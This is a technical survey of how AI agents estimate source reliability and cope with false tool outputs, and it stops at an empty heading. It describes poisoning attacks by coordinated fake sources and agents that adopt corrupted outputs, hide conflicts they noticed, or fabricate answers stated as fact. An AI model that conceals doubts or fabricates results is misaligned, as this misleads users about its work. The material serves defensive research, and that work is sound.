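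Methods designed for dependent models have had mixed results. Hossain and colleagues tested rules that use shared errors to decide which majority decisions to trust. The best rule depended on the pattern of errors, and none consistently beat plain majority voting. On eight fact-checking datasets, a program trained to choose the best rule picked plain majority voting every time, even with 100 labelled examples for each.

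Greater independence did not always improve accuracy either. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker ones, the panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes, and its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time. The three strongest judges were right 93.3% of the time, although they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes.

Changing the number of votes required can still help when one kind of mistake is worse than another. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) describes a model of shared errors fitted to the votes of 28 language models. When voters share errors, even a very large committee still makes some mistakes, and the best voting threshold can differ from the best one for independent voters. To avoid accepting false claims, an agent could require more than a simple majority, but it needs past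 cases with known answers to set the threshold.

### What a few labels are worth

In Berti-Equille's test, using a few labelled questions to choose the best agent worked better than any way of combining the agents' answers. Five labelled questions were enough to beat BP-TD, which uses no labels, on MMLU, and 20 were enough on ARC-Challenge. With 20 labels, the chosen agent answered 80.5% of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 71.1% for BP-TD. A small test worked partly because the four Qwen agents were far more accurate than the others, so choosing any of them gave a good result.

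Other uses of the labels were less effective. When Berti-Equille used ten labels to tune BP-TD's agreement threshold on MMLU, the method scored 0.669, while a rule that set the threshold without labels scored 0.713. Tuning became worthwhile only at about 40 labels. Holding up to 20% of the questions at their known answers changed accuracy on the other MMLU questions by at most 0.001.

The choice of questions to label also matters, because a question that every model answers the same way doesn't help identify the best one. In *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2025) start by treating every model as equally likely to be the best. They then get the correct answer to the question on which the most likely candidates differ most, update the probabilities and repeat. In tests with 156 models and 23 datasets, this method found the best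 model with up to 82% fewer labels than the strongest alternative.

One good model also beat a vote in several other tests. Kohli's best judge scored 84.2% on one dataset, compared with 77.7% for the panel of nine. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best model scored 90.5% and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of those questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

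Combining models can still beat using the best single one. The method that Rozza and colleagues tested with eight sampled answers per model scored 76.9%, compared with 75.0% for the best single model. Most of the gain came from arithmetic problems, where the best model overall got only 57.5% right and another got 74.2%. An agent that chooses one source using a few labels should therefore take them from the kind of question it needs to answer.

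## Keeping reliability estimates inside a working agent

Truth discovery starts from a table that lists which source gave which answer to which question. An agent has only search results, summaries and database rows, so it must build the table from them before it can estimate anything.

### Turning text into comparable claims

Software first has to recognise when two texts give the same answer. In their survey, Li and colleagues give the example of Mount Everest's height, where "29,029 feet" and "8848 meters" look like a conflict but are the same value. A source may also answer one question several times, as when a Wikipedia contributor edits an entry repeatedly. If the answers have dates, the agent can keep the latest.

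If an agent fails to match different spellings of the same name, it splits the votes for the right answer, which helps sources that lie. *Epistemic Typing as a PostgreSQL Table Access Method* (2026) gives the example of a book's author who appears as both "O'Leary, Timothy J." and "Timothy J O'Leary". A coordinated group can avoid this split by repeating one false name exactly. If six honest sources split evenly between three spellings, three fake sources are enough to win the vote.

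An agent can put the same question to each source's text and compare the short answers, or it can extract claims from each message as it arrives. A prototype in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extracts claims this way and keeps the passage that supports each one. If information about a claim's origin is missing or contradictory, the prototype sends the claim for verification before storing it for important uses.

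### Deciding what counts as one source

An agent that treats every web address as a new source will never build a record for any of them. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a shared store where agents rate the tools, websites and other agents they use. Cairn ignores parts of an address that don't affect how a service behaves, such as a sort order, but it keeps individual PubMed records separate because their contents differ.

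The right level of detail for reliability estimates also depends on how much data there is. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, estimated the reliability of web sources from 2.8 billion claims that Google's software had extracted. Ideally, they would have rated each page separately on each attribute, such as dates of birth, but 74% of pages had fewer than five claims. Their method therefore merges small sources into larger ones. If a website has two claims each about dates of birth, places of birth and gender, the method rates the site once, on all six.

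The agent also needs to distinguish new observations from repetitions. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) works out how much each should change a belief. Suppose a yes/no question starts at even odds, and the agent's estimate of a source's reliability is a Beta(4,1) distribution, with a mean of 0.8. One "yes" raises the probability of yes to 0.80. What a second "yes" adds depends on where it came from:

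| Second report | Probability of yes |
|---|---|
| Another site repeats the first report | 0.80 |
| The same source makes a new observation | 0.91 |
| A different source makes its own observation | 0.94 |

A second observation from the same source is worth slightly less than one from a different source, because if the first source is unreliable, both of its reports are doubtful.

The agent can store, with dates, how many of each source's answers to each kind of question proved right and wrong. These records can matter more than the method for updating beliefs. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) simulated a memory that receives contradictory claims about a changing fact. When all claims were assumed to be equally reliable, Bayesian updating gave the current value 67% of the time, compared with 74% for keeping the newest claim. When Bayesian updating used each source's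 true reliability, it gave the current value every time.

### Reliability-Aware RAG

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means finding documents relevant to a question and giving them to a language model to answer from. Ordinary RAG selects documents by relevance, whoever wrote them. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, added a truth-discovery loop to make Reliability-Aware RAG, or RA-RAG. Before the system goes into use, it estimates reliability without an answer key:

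1. It generates questions that the sources' documents can answer.
2. For each question and source, a language model answers from that source's documents alone, or replies "I don't know".
3. A second model checks whether the documents support the answer. If they don't, the system changes the answer to "I don't know".
4. A third model groups answers that mean the same thing.
5. The system takes a vote on each question, with equal weights at first. A source's reliability is the share of its answers that match the winners, not counting "I don't know".
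6. The system converts the reliabilities into new weights and repeats the vote until the weights settle.

With N sources, a source of reliability w gets the weight Nw − 1. For nine sources, the weights are 7.1, 3.5 and −0.1 at reliabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The log-odds formula for nine possible false answers gives 4.4, 2.2 and 0, which are in almost the same proportions.

When a user asks a question, RA-RAG queries sources from most to least reliable until four have given a relevant answer, then takes a weighted vote among those four. Because code counts the votes, the result doesn't depend on whether a language model uses reliability labels in its prompt.

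Hwang and colleagues tested the system on three sets of trivia and search questions, using 200 questions from each to estimate reliability and 1,400 to measure accuracy. They created artificial sources that each covered 60% of the questions. In the hardest test, each of nine sources was right either 90% or 10% of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on one question set, with a small Llama model reading the documents.

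| Method | 1 unreliable source | 4 unreliable | 5 unreliable | 7 unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 61.2 | 45.8 | 40.9 | 29.4 |
| Majority vote | 74.0 | 63.4 | 55.7 | 32.7 |
| RA-RAG | 73.7 | 69.6 | 67.2 | 55.8 |
| Weighted vote with the true reliabilities | 74.5 | 69.9 | 67.0 | 55.8 |

RA-RAG did about as well as a vote that used the sources' true reliabilities. With seven unreliable sources, Robust RAG, an earlier defence that assumes most retrieved documents are trustworthy, scored 20.1%, lower than the 25.3% the model scored with no documents.

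RA-RAG worked even when seven of the nine sources were usually wrong, because each unreliable source picked one of nine false answers at random, so any two of them seldom agreed. The test shows that RA-RAG can handle many independent bad sources, but not that it can handle a coordinated group.

Stopping at four relevant sources also makes the method practical to run. With 1,000 sources, it reduced the text processed per question from about 627,000 tokens to 5,400, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. Accuracy was 68.9% when the four most reliable sources were used without checking whether they had anything relevant.

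Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of two politicians and an account on X that posts breaking news. They turned each claim into a yes/no question and had GPT-4o-mini answer it from Google News results.

| Source | Claims | Actual share true | Estimated share true | Claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 0.165 | 0.175 | 94.9% |
| Politician B | 104 | 0.606 | 0.539 | 93.2% |
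| X account | 244 | 0.738 | 0.660 | 79.5% |

The results for the politicians are good, but the task was probably easier than usual. The claims came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, so the search may have found published fact-checks of the same claims. The X account is a better test because its posts were recent and had less coverage. There, the method was about six percentage points more accurate than calling every post true, which would have been right 73.8% of the time. Hwang and colleagues expect the method to be difficult to apply to specialised topics, where there are few other sources to compare.

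### Separating a source's errors from misreadings

If an agent misreads a correct page and later finds its answer was wrong, it may blame the page. Knowledge-Based Trust was designed to avoid this mistake. Google used 16 programs, called extractors, to turn web pages into claims, and extraction errors were far more common than errors on the pages.

Dong and colleagues illustrate the problem with eight pages and five extractors. Four pages give Barack Obama's nationality as USA, two give Kenya and two don't mention it. Some extractors make mistakes, so the output contains 12 extractions of "USA" and 12 of "Kenya". If a method treats every combination of page and extractor as a separate source, the two values tie.

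Knowledge-Based Trust first estimates whether a page makes a claim, then whether the claim is true. The first step uses two rates for each extractor. R is the probability that it finds a claim that is on the page, and Q is the probability that it reports one that isn't. When an extractor reports a claim, it adds ln(R/Q) to the log-odds that the page makes that claim. When it doesn't report the claim, it adds ln((1 − R)/(1 − Q)), which is usually negative.

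The best extractor in the example has an R of 0.99 and a Q of 0.01, so it adds 4.6 to a claim's total if it reports the claim and subtracts 4.6 if it doesn't. One of the worst extractors adds only 0.4, and it was the only one to report "USA" from a page that says Kenya. The total for that claim is −9.4, so the method gives a probability near zero that the page says USA.

Once the misreadings are gone, four pages support USA and two support Kenya. If each page has an accuracy of 0.6 and there are ten possible false values, USA has a probability of 0.995. The loop then updates its accuracy estimates for the pages and the extractors separately.

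On Google's data, this separation reduced the mean squared error of the probabilities from 0.131 to 0.105, and merging small sources reduced it further to 0.090. The separation didn't improve the ranking of true claims above false ones. Dong and colleagues reduced the two-step method's error more, from 0.105 to 0.054, by using Freebase, a public database of facts, to set the starting reliabilities.

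They also examined 100 websites with scores above 0.9 by hand and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a high PageRank, Google's measure of how prominently other pages link to a site. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by Knowledge-Based Trust. The method didn't detect copying between websites.

RA-RAG shows the same problem with a language model as the reader. When a source's documents were irrelevant, the small Llama model still gave the correct answer 26% of the time, presumably from memory, and an unsupported answer 23% of the time. Without the check in step 3, these answers would count for or against the source. Hwang and colleagues tested the check with four unreliable sources that covered few questions and one reliable source that covered many. Accuracy was 49.0% without the check and 53.7% with it, close to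 the 54.1% achieved with the true reliabilities.

An agent that uses one model to read everything has no other extractor to compare it with. Rereading with the same model may not help, since copies of a model tend to repeat its mistakes. But if the agent has kept the original passage, it can have a different model check the passage before lowering the source's score.

### The first encounter with a source

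An agent has no record for a source it has never used, so it needs a starting estimate of that source's reliability. One option is a fixed trust level for the channel a claim came through, such as a high level for the user's own files and a low one for web pages. Singh proposes using either the channel's trust level or a score for how confident the text sounds, whichever is lower, so that confident wording can't raise a claim above its channel's level. This is useful because wording is easy to fake. When Singh wrote false claims in an authoritative style, a language model gave them an average reliability of 0.96.

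In Singh's simulation, four trusted reports established a fact and an attacker then sent up to 50 false reports through a channel with a trust level of 0.2. The false reports never changed the stored belief, but ten were enough to defeat a majority vote, and one was enough when the memory kept the newest claim.

With two possible values, a report of reliability 0.2 divides the odds of its claim by four, so the false reports made the true value look more certain. But the defence failed once the channel's reliability level exceeded about 0.55. With more possible values, even a lower level can be unsafe. For example, with five values and a reliability of 0.9 for each of the four trusted reports, Singh's formula implies that 27 false reports at a level of 0.3 would change the belief.

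Fixed trust levels also block true corrections from low-trust channels. When Singh sent accurate corrections through a channel with a level of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. A trusted tool may also pass on a claim from an untrusted page. In the simulation, these claims always succeeded if they took on the tool's trust level and always failed if they kept the page's. Singh did not build the tracking needed to keep the page's level. *SoK*, a survey of agent security by Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), recommends labelling data with its source as it enters the system, so that later steps can use the label.

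An agent can also start from outside ratings. In Cairn, an unrated source has a score of 0.5 and a confidence of 0, which distinguishes it from a source with many mixed ratings. One completely negative rating lowers the score only to 0.458, so a single rater can't ruin a source's reputation. But when Chard and colleagues searched Cairn by task, the source that an agent had used appeared in the top five results only 34% of the time if most of its ratings were negative, and 72% of the time otherwise. An agent therefore shouldn't assume that a source is safe because a search found no warnings.

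Popularity is a poor substitute for ratings of quality. Chard and colleagues had a language model rate comments by 5,000 agents on the social platform Moltbook. An agent's average rating barely correlated with its upvotes.

The third option is a Beta prior, which works like a record of imaginary past answers. Beta(4,1) represents four right answers and one wrong one, and Beta(40,10) represents 40 right and 10 wrong. Both give an estimated reliability of 0.8, but after five wrong answers in a row the first estimate falls to 0.40 and the second only to 0.73. An agent can base the prior on its experience with similar sources and use larger counts if those sources were all about equally reliable.

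### Reliability that changes over time

A source can become unreliable after a change of owner or a software fault. Suppose a source starts at Beta(4,1) and gives 20 correct answers. Its counts are then 24 right and 1 wrong, for an estimated reliability of 0.96. If every later answer is wrong, the estimate falls below one half only after the 24th.

The agent can react faster by gradually giving old results less weight. Before adding each new result, it multiplies both counts by a number such as 0.9. The 20 correct answers then leave counts of about 9.3 correct and 0.1 wrong, and 7 wrong answers are enough to bring the estimate below one half.

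Forgetting makes the estimate less precise. Once the source has a long record, a multiplier of 0.9 keeps the sum of the two counts at 10 or below. If the source's accuracy stays at 80%, the standard error of the estimate stays at about 0.09, the same as for a simple average of 19 answers. Without forgetting, the standard error would fall to 0.04 after 100 answers and 0.013 after 1,000.

| Multiplier | Wrong answers needed to fall below one half | Long-run standard error for a source that is right 80% of the time |
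|---|---|---|
| 1 (no forgetting) | 24 | Approaches 0 |
| 0.99 | 19 | 0.03 |
| 0.95 | 11 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.09 |

In this calculation, the starting Beta(4,1) loses weight along with the real answers. Cairn discounts only the ratings and keeps its prior at full weight. Under that rule, the example would take 10 wrong answers instead of 7.

Cairn also discounts ratings by age instead of by number of answers, halving a rating's weight every three days. Twenty ratings count as 10 after three days and as 0.02 after a month. That rate may suit an online service that can break overnight, but it is far too fast for a reference database that an agent consults once a month.

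All of these figures assume that the agent finds out when an answer was wrong, but it gets no new evidence about a source it has stopped using. Chard and colleagues simulated agents that chose which other agents to ask and then rated them. When the agents chose at random, the ratings identified persistent liars perfectly, with an F1 of 1.00. When they chose in proportion to trust, the F1 was 0.94. When they used only agents above a minimum score, it fell to 0.07, because the liars received too few requests to build a bad record. An agent should therefore keep sampling sources it doubts, on questions where a wrong answer does little harm.

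### Sources that lie selectively

Some sources may be honest when a lie would be easy to detect and dishonest when it would not. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) models a seller who sometimes describes a bad product as good. If u is the share of bad products the seller lies about and γ is the share of those lies that the rating system records, the seller's trust score settles at

(1 − u)/(1 − u + γu)

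Suppose the seller lies about half of the bad products and the system records 20% of the lies. The score settles at 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, although the true figure is 0.5. An agent that knew the detection rate could calculate the true figure from the score. But if the seller lies only where nobody checks, the detection rate is zero and the score rises to 1.

The same problem occurs when some questions matter more than others. *Safeguarding the Truth of High-Value Price Oracle Task* (2024) points out that malicious users may behave honestly on a task worth $1 and cheat when more is at stake. A hundred correct opening times are therefore weak evidence that a site will give the right bank details for a payment. Keeping separate records for different topics and stakes helps, but it leaves less data for each estimate. It also can't reveal a source's first important lie, so the agent needs an independent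 check for high-stakes claims.

### Groups that coordinate

Truth-discovery methods usually add up the weights of the sources behind each answer, so a group can gain influence by adding members. *Epistemic Typing as a PostgreSQL Table Access Method* shows this for four well-known methods, including TruthFinder and ACCU. In ACCU, each new member helps the group as long as the method rates that member as better than a random guess.

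An attacker may need only a few fake sources. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) studied CRH, a method that gives more weight to workers whose answers are close to the current estimates. The data came from 38 workers who had scored the sentiment of 700 documents from −100 to 100. When malicious workers made up 10% of the total, or about four workers, the average squared error rose to 93.69, which corresponds to a shift of roughly 10 points.

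Two proposed defences each substantially reduced the error. The first divides the workers into groups and takes the median of the groups' weighted averages. A few malicious workers can distort their groups' averages, but the median changes little unless they affect about half of the groups. The second defence estimates how much each worker influences the result and removes suspicious workers.

Coordination matters more than the number of bad sources. According to *RDPP-TD* (2025), CRH copes well with many malicious workers who act separately, but colluding workers can succeed if they make up just over half of the workers on a single task, even if they are a minority of all workers. Similarly, in Cairn's simulations, false negative ratings did little harm while the dishonest raters were a minority, but as they approached half of the total, almost every honest agent received a bad score.

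*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) tested peer prediction, a defence that doesn't simply reward agreement with the majority. The test added four coordinated sources that contradicted every claim. Majority-based scoring rewarded these sources and ranked another deceptive source above the truthful ones. Peer prediction gave the four sources scores near zero and ranked the others correctly.

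Peer prediction typically scores two sources by how often they agree on the same question, minus how often their answers match across different questions. Sources that say "false" to everything match equally often in both cases, so they score zero. A group that shared a list of specific lies and was honest about everything else would be harder to catch, because its answers would vary from question to question as honest answers do.

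## How agents respond to wrong tool outputs

An agent that has no record of a tool's reliability must judge each output by its content and the model's prior knowledge. In experiments, agents often accept false tool outputs, even on questions they can answer correctly without the tool.

### Fourteen models and three faulty tools

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang and colleagues gave 14 models three tasks, each with its own tool. The agents answered 418 factual questions using web search, summarised 45 papers and novels with a sub-agent's help, and solved 300 arithmetic problems with a code executor. The researchers then changed only the part of each output that affected the answer:

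- **Search:** a language model rewrote the results to support a false answer that had once been true or was easy to confuse with the right one. For example, the results named Olaf Scholz, a former German chancellor, as the current one.
- **Sub-agent:** each five-sentence summary contained one false main claim, for example that the Transformer, the design behind most language models, uses convolution instead of attention.
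- **Code executor:** software multiplied or divided every printed number by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed its sign in half of the problems.

Each model also did every task three times without tools. The adoption rate covers all corrupted outputs that reached the agent. The override rate is the adoption rate on items that the model got right in at least two of those attempts. The override rate is a better measure of misplaced trust, because an agent that doesn't know an answer has little choice but to rely on the tool.

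| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Range across models | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 41–83% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 23–61% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 5–60% | 33.5% |

No model resisted false outputs from all three tools. Muse-Glimmer-30B adopted 4.9% of the false calculations but 67.7% of the false search answers. The four GPT models in the main test solved 85–94% of the arithmetic problems alone, yet they abandoned 49–60% of their correct answers for the faulty executor's output. Both Qwen models adopted fewer false outputs when they reasoned at length before answering. The smaller model's adoption of false search answers fell from 82% to 63%.

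Yang and colleagues also tested four more capable models on 90 of the search questions:

| Model | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% |

These override rates are imprecise, partly because they rely on a single attempt without the tool. The 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5 is 14% to 55%. The leading companies have also since released stronger models.

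More capable models don't always rely less on tools. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) gave small Qwen models a tool that classifies items in a network. Agreement with the tool rose from 60% to 98% as model size increased from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Agreeing is a mistake only when the tool is wrong, but the larger models added almost no judgement of their own.

### How much of the trust was misplaced

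The search test was harsh because it replaced the right answer with the false one throughout the results, kept the results' original web domains, and returned the same falsehood in further searches. The agent therefore saw apparently separate sites agreeing, which would outweigh a moderately confident memory if the sites were independent.

That defence is strongest for facts that change, because the model's memory of them may be out of date. But the agents overrode their correct memories almost as often on questions whose answers never change (54%) as on questions whose answers change fast (56%).

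Trusting a code executor over mental arithmetic is also sensible, since real executors very rarely return wrong numbers. But this fault altered every number the program printed, so an agent could have detected it by printing a number it already knew.

Some of the highest rates also call for caution. When agents used a sub-agent's report to answer multiple-choice questions about long documents, they adopted 94.7% of the false claims, and the override rate was 91.9%. Without the report, the models were right only 40% of the time on four-option questions, so some of the "correct" answers that the report overrode were probably guesses.

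Agents may be less likely to accept mistakes that tools make on their own than planted ones. *ToolGate* (2026) examined a model that uses tools to interpret images. In 309 cases, the model had the right answer before the tool call and the tool was wrong. The model changed to a wrong answer in 43 of them (13.9%). These figures depend on another model's judgement of which outputs were wrong, and two rounds of judging disagreed on 35% of the cases.

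An agent can do worse with persistently false evidence than with none. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang and colleagues kept the agent's instructions and available actions the same and changed only what its searches returned. GPT-4o, an older model, scored 65.8 out of 100 with correct results, 52.7 with no evidence, and 2.8 with text from the wrong pages. A small Qwen model recovered when only the early results were misleading, scoring 39.1, compared with 44.8 when all the results were correct and 22.3 with no evidence.

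### Errors the model already finds plausible

Agents reject some falsehoods more readily than others. In tests by Yang and colleagues, agents adopted 68.0% of plausible false answers in search results, compared with 12.6% of answers to an unrelated question, such as "11" as the name of the German chancellor. They adopted 56% of false calculations that kept the right sign but only 15% of those that reversed it.

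Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured plausibility separately for each model. They recorded the probability that a model gave to each possible answer before it saw any outside evidence. They then showed it an answer, either as a tool output or as a statement from the user, and measured how the odds changed. Their formula compares the answer shown with the true answer:

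final odds = (initial odds)ʷ × push

The push is the effect of the evidence, and w is the weight the model gives its initial odds. Under Bayes' rule, w is 1. In nine models doing arithmetic, w was between 0.20 and 0.65, so every model gave too little weight to its initial odds.

Suppose a tool output multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by 50. If the model initially considered that answer half as likely as the true one, Bayes' rule gives final odds of 25 to 1 in its favour. If the model considered it a thousand times less likely, the final odds are 20 to 1 against it. If the model instead underweights its prior odds by raising them to the power w = 0.5, the final odds favour the wrong answer by 35 to 1 in the first case and 1.6 to 1 in the second. Putting less weight on prior belief makes a model easier to mislead in general, but a plausible error is still more likely to mislead it than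 an implausible one.

To test this, Kawada and Kellis found each model's most common wrong answer to a problem and compared it with other wrong answers about equally far from the truth. Gemma-4-31B adopted its own common mistake 65.4% of the time and the alternatives 6.4% of the time. All nine models adopted their own common mistakes more often than the alternatives, though the difference was small in models that accepted nearly everything.

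Before the tool output arrived, the models assigned a higher probability to their usual mistake than to the correct answer on 77–96% of the problems in this comparison, depending on the model. The false output then matched an error the model was already likely to make, so the agent had little reason to look further.

A plausible error can also pass a quick check. The answer to 4 × 28 + 15 is 127. A model that checks only the last digit can reject a tool output of 138 but not one of 137.

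Even a perfect Bayesian agent would find a plausible error more convincing than an implausible one, but it would allow for a tool that tends to make the same mistakes as the agent. By ACCU's formula, an output from a tool that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds of its answer by 900 if the tool's errors are spread evenly over 100 values. If half of the errors take the same value, the multiplier for that value is only 18. Kawada and Kellis point out that tests with arbitrary wrong values can miss the errors that a model and its tool share.

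The same false value can help a model that has almost no chance of solving a problem. On the hardest problems, showing a near miss raised the share of correct answers from 0.4% to 15.6%, presumably because it pointed the model towards the right range. On easier problems, near misses lowered the share from 76.3% to 22.4% in one case and from 100% to 40.8% in another. How much an agent should rely on a tool therefore depends on the agent's ability as well as the tool's.

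### Noticing an error without acting on it

Agents often detect that something is wrong with a tool's output. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, nearly every model ran more code when the executor's output was false. When the two Qwen reasoning models adopted a false calculation in their answers, their reasoning still mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases, and the correct value in 73% and 64%.

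The agents seldom mentioned these doubts in their final answers. Across search and code, 4.2% of the answers that adopted false content included a warning. Most of the warnings came from Muse, and the rate for the other 13 models was 1.5%.

Models from other companies mentioned fewer conflicts, but they may have detected more than the records show. The GPT and Gemini models provided only summaries of their reasoning, and many answers had no summary. A mention of conflict could also refer to a minor problem, such as rounding.

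An agent that expresses doubt won't necessarily act cautiously. When Zhang and colleagues gave a small Qwen model misleading search results, it was less likely to recover if it hedged more in its first step.

Kawada and Kellis tested more directly whether models adopt wrong answers that they can identify as wrong. They gave 12 models logic puzzles whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find. Each model first judged a wrong solution, then was asked in a separate conversation to solve the puzzle with that solution supplied as evidence. The models adopted 93–100% of the solutions they had rejected. Qwen3-32B rejected every wrong solution when checking but adopted all of them when solving the puzzles.

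The models could check these solutions, but when they had to give an answer, they apparently either didn't check or didn't use the result. On science problems where they could write out their work before answering, 10 of the 12 models typically wrote no more than 33 tokens first. Gemma-4-31B wrote more, and its adoption rate was 45% in its shortest answers and 21% in its longest. Problems that prompted longer answers may have differed in other ways, but the pattern fits the lower adoption that Yang and colleagues found when Qwen models reasoned at length.

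How agents respond also depends on how the tool fails. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents in 2,100 runs with faulty files, databases and web services. Between 6% and 26% of the runs, depending on the agent, ended in a wrong answer stated as fact. Tools that returned partial data caused the most fabrication, at up to 38%. When a tool refused access, the agents were more likely to admit failure.

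### Tool results and plain text

Agents might trust a claim more just because it is formatted as a tool result. Yang and colleagues tested this by giving six models the same false content from either a tool or the user. For calculations, the models adopted the false number 40.2% of the time when it came from the code executor and 1.8% when the user supplied it. For search results and summaries, they adopted the false content about as often from the user as from the tool. The calculation test also changed more than the format, because the models with the executor were instructed to use it.

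Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, studied a case that can arise when agents keep notes. An agent writes down an unchecked guess, and days later the guess comes back as a database record with an identifier and a date. It now looks like a fact that someone looked up, although no new evidence supports it.

Bronder asked Claude Opus 5 for the colour code of an invented item. The model could choose one of three codes or abstain, and it had no other knowledge of the item. In the first experiment, it adopted a false code as follows:

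| Where the false code appeared | False codes adopted |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 of 24 |
| In an earlier statement by the assistant | 0 of 22 |
| In a tool result | 14 of 24 |
| In a tool result marked "unchecked" | 15 of 24 |

A repeat of the main comparison four days later gave 7 of 24 for the tool result and 0 of 24 for the assistant's statement. The simple explanation was that tool results carry more authority than text.

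A third experiment did not support that explanation. Bronder told the model in advance to inspect two records, one in a tool result and one in plain text, and placed both in the same final message. The model adopted the false code in 57 of 60 cases when it was in the tool result and in all 60 when it was in plain text. These rates are too close to 100% to show that the two formats are equally persuasive, but they do show that the model can adopt a false record that isn't in a tool result. In the earlier experiments, the instructions told the model to retrieve a record, and only the tool result satisfied that instruction.

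The "unchecked" label came with other cautionary notes, including one that retrieval is not verification. The label did not reduce the number of false codes the model adopted, but correct answers fell from 11 of 12 to 3 of 12. The model couldn't distinguish true records from false ones, so it was probably chance that the losses were concentrated among the true records. Overall, it followed 25 of 36 records without the label and 18 of 36 with it. A warning on every record can make an agent more hesitant, but it doesn't help the agent identify which records are false.

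In a separate run, Bronder gave the model a free checking tool that was always right. The model used it in all 144 trials and never adopted a false code.

### Remedies and what they cost

A remedy can reduce adoption of wrong outputs by making an agent distrust every tool, so tests must also measure accuracy when the outputs are correct. Yang and colleagues measured both for three added instructions. "Compare" tells the agent to weigh the output against its own knowledge and the requirements of the task. "Verify" tells it to check in a different way if it sees a conflict. "Disclose" tells it to report conflicting claims and explain its choice. The table shows the average change for six models, in percentage points.

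| Instruction | Tool | Adoption of false outputs | Accuracy with correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare | Search | −5.3 | −3.3 |
| Compare | Sub-agent | −9.8 | −4.5 |
| Compare | Code executor | −9.0 | +0.2 |
| Verify | Search | −4.0 | −0.1 |
| Verify | Sub-agent | −4.0 | +1.8 |
| Verify | Code executor | −9.8 | +0.1 |
| Disclose | Search | −2.9 | −0.9 |
| Disclose | Sub-agent | −1.0 | −1.8 |
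| Disclose | Code executor | −1.6 | +0.1 |

Part of the gain from "Compare" came from making agents doubt good tools. If avoiding a false answer matters as much as keeping a correct one, these averages imply that "Compare" helps on balance only when more than about 38% of outputs are false in search, or about 31% for sub-agents. The true thresholds are probably higher, because an agent that rejects a false answer may still give another wrong one.

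In search, almost all of the accuracy loss came from Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy with correct results fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. In the runs with false results, it encountered the false answer on only 204 of the 418 questions, compared with about 378 before, so it was probably answering from memory more often. The other five models lost almost no accuracy on average. With the sub-agent, the trade-off was clearer for GPT-OSS-20B, whose adoption rate fell from 54.9% to 32.2% while its accuracy with correct summaries fell from 75.7% to 64.2%.

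The "Verify" instruction reduced adoption of wrong outputs without a measurable loss of accuracy, but its effect varied between models. In search, it clearly helped only two of the six. Searching again returned the same false answer, so the instruction had little chance to work. It may help more when an agent can reach an independent source.

Reliability labels had a small effect. Marking search results as "low" reliability and telling the agent to consider the label reduced adoption by 4.0 points. Without that instruction, no label had a statistically clear effect. Yang and colleagues attached the labels only to false results, so the test does not show how much a wrong "low" label on a good result would reduce accuracy.

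They also tried to train three models to resist false search results. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, raised GPT-OSS-20B's adoption rate by 12.1 points and lowered its accuracy with correct results by 11.0. Adding examples of successful resistance did not fix this. Training on pairs of better and worse responses reduced adoption by 4.8 points in Qwen3-30B and by less than 1.5 points in the other two models. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, largely preserved accuracy but did not reliably reduce adoption. The training sets were small, with at most 258 examples for fine-tuning, 327 pairs of responses and 452 questions for reinforcement learning, so larger sets might work better.

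Activation steering changes a model's internal state while it produces an answer. Yang and colleagues found that a simple classifier could use this state to distinguish false calculations from correct ones almost perfectly, even when the model had accepted both. They then shifted the state in the direction associated with false outputs. A mild shift reduced Qwen3-30B's adoption rate from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy with false outputs from 23% to 29%, while accuracy with correct outputs stayed at 100%. A shift four times as strong cut adoption to 3%, but accuracy with correct outputs fell to 10%. In Gemma-4-31B, even the mild shift reduced accuracy with false outputs from 17% to 7%.

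A separate program can also check the agent's claims against the tools' outputs. Kaynar and colleagues used a monitor that did this and prompted the agent to correct any problems. The share of runs with a correct result rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabricated answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. This check can catch claims that the outputs don't support, but not false claims that came from the tools themselves.

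Zhang and colleagues found that rejecting bad evidence helps an agent only if it has a reliable fallback. This finding came partly from tests of a filter that accepted a search result only if repeated queries gave consistent outputs. With a small Qwen model and heavy corruption, the filter rejected nearly all false results but gave only a limited gain. With a Llama model, it reduced accuracy.

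## How models use the identity of a source

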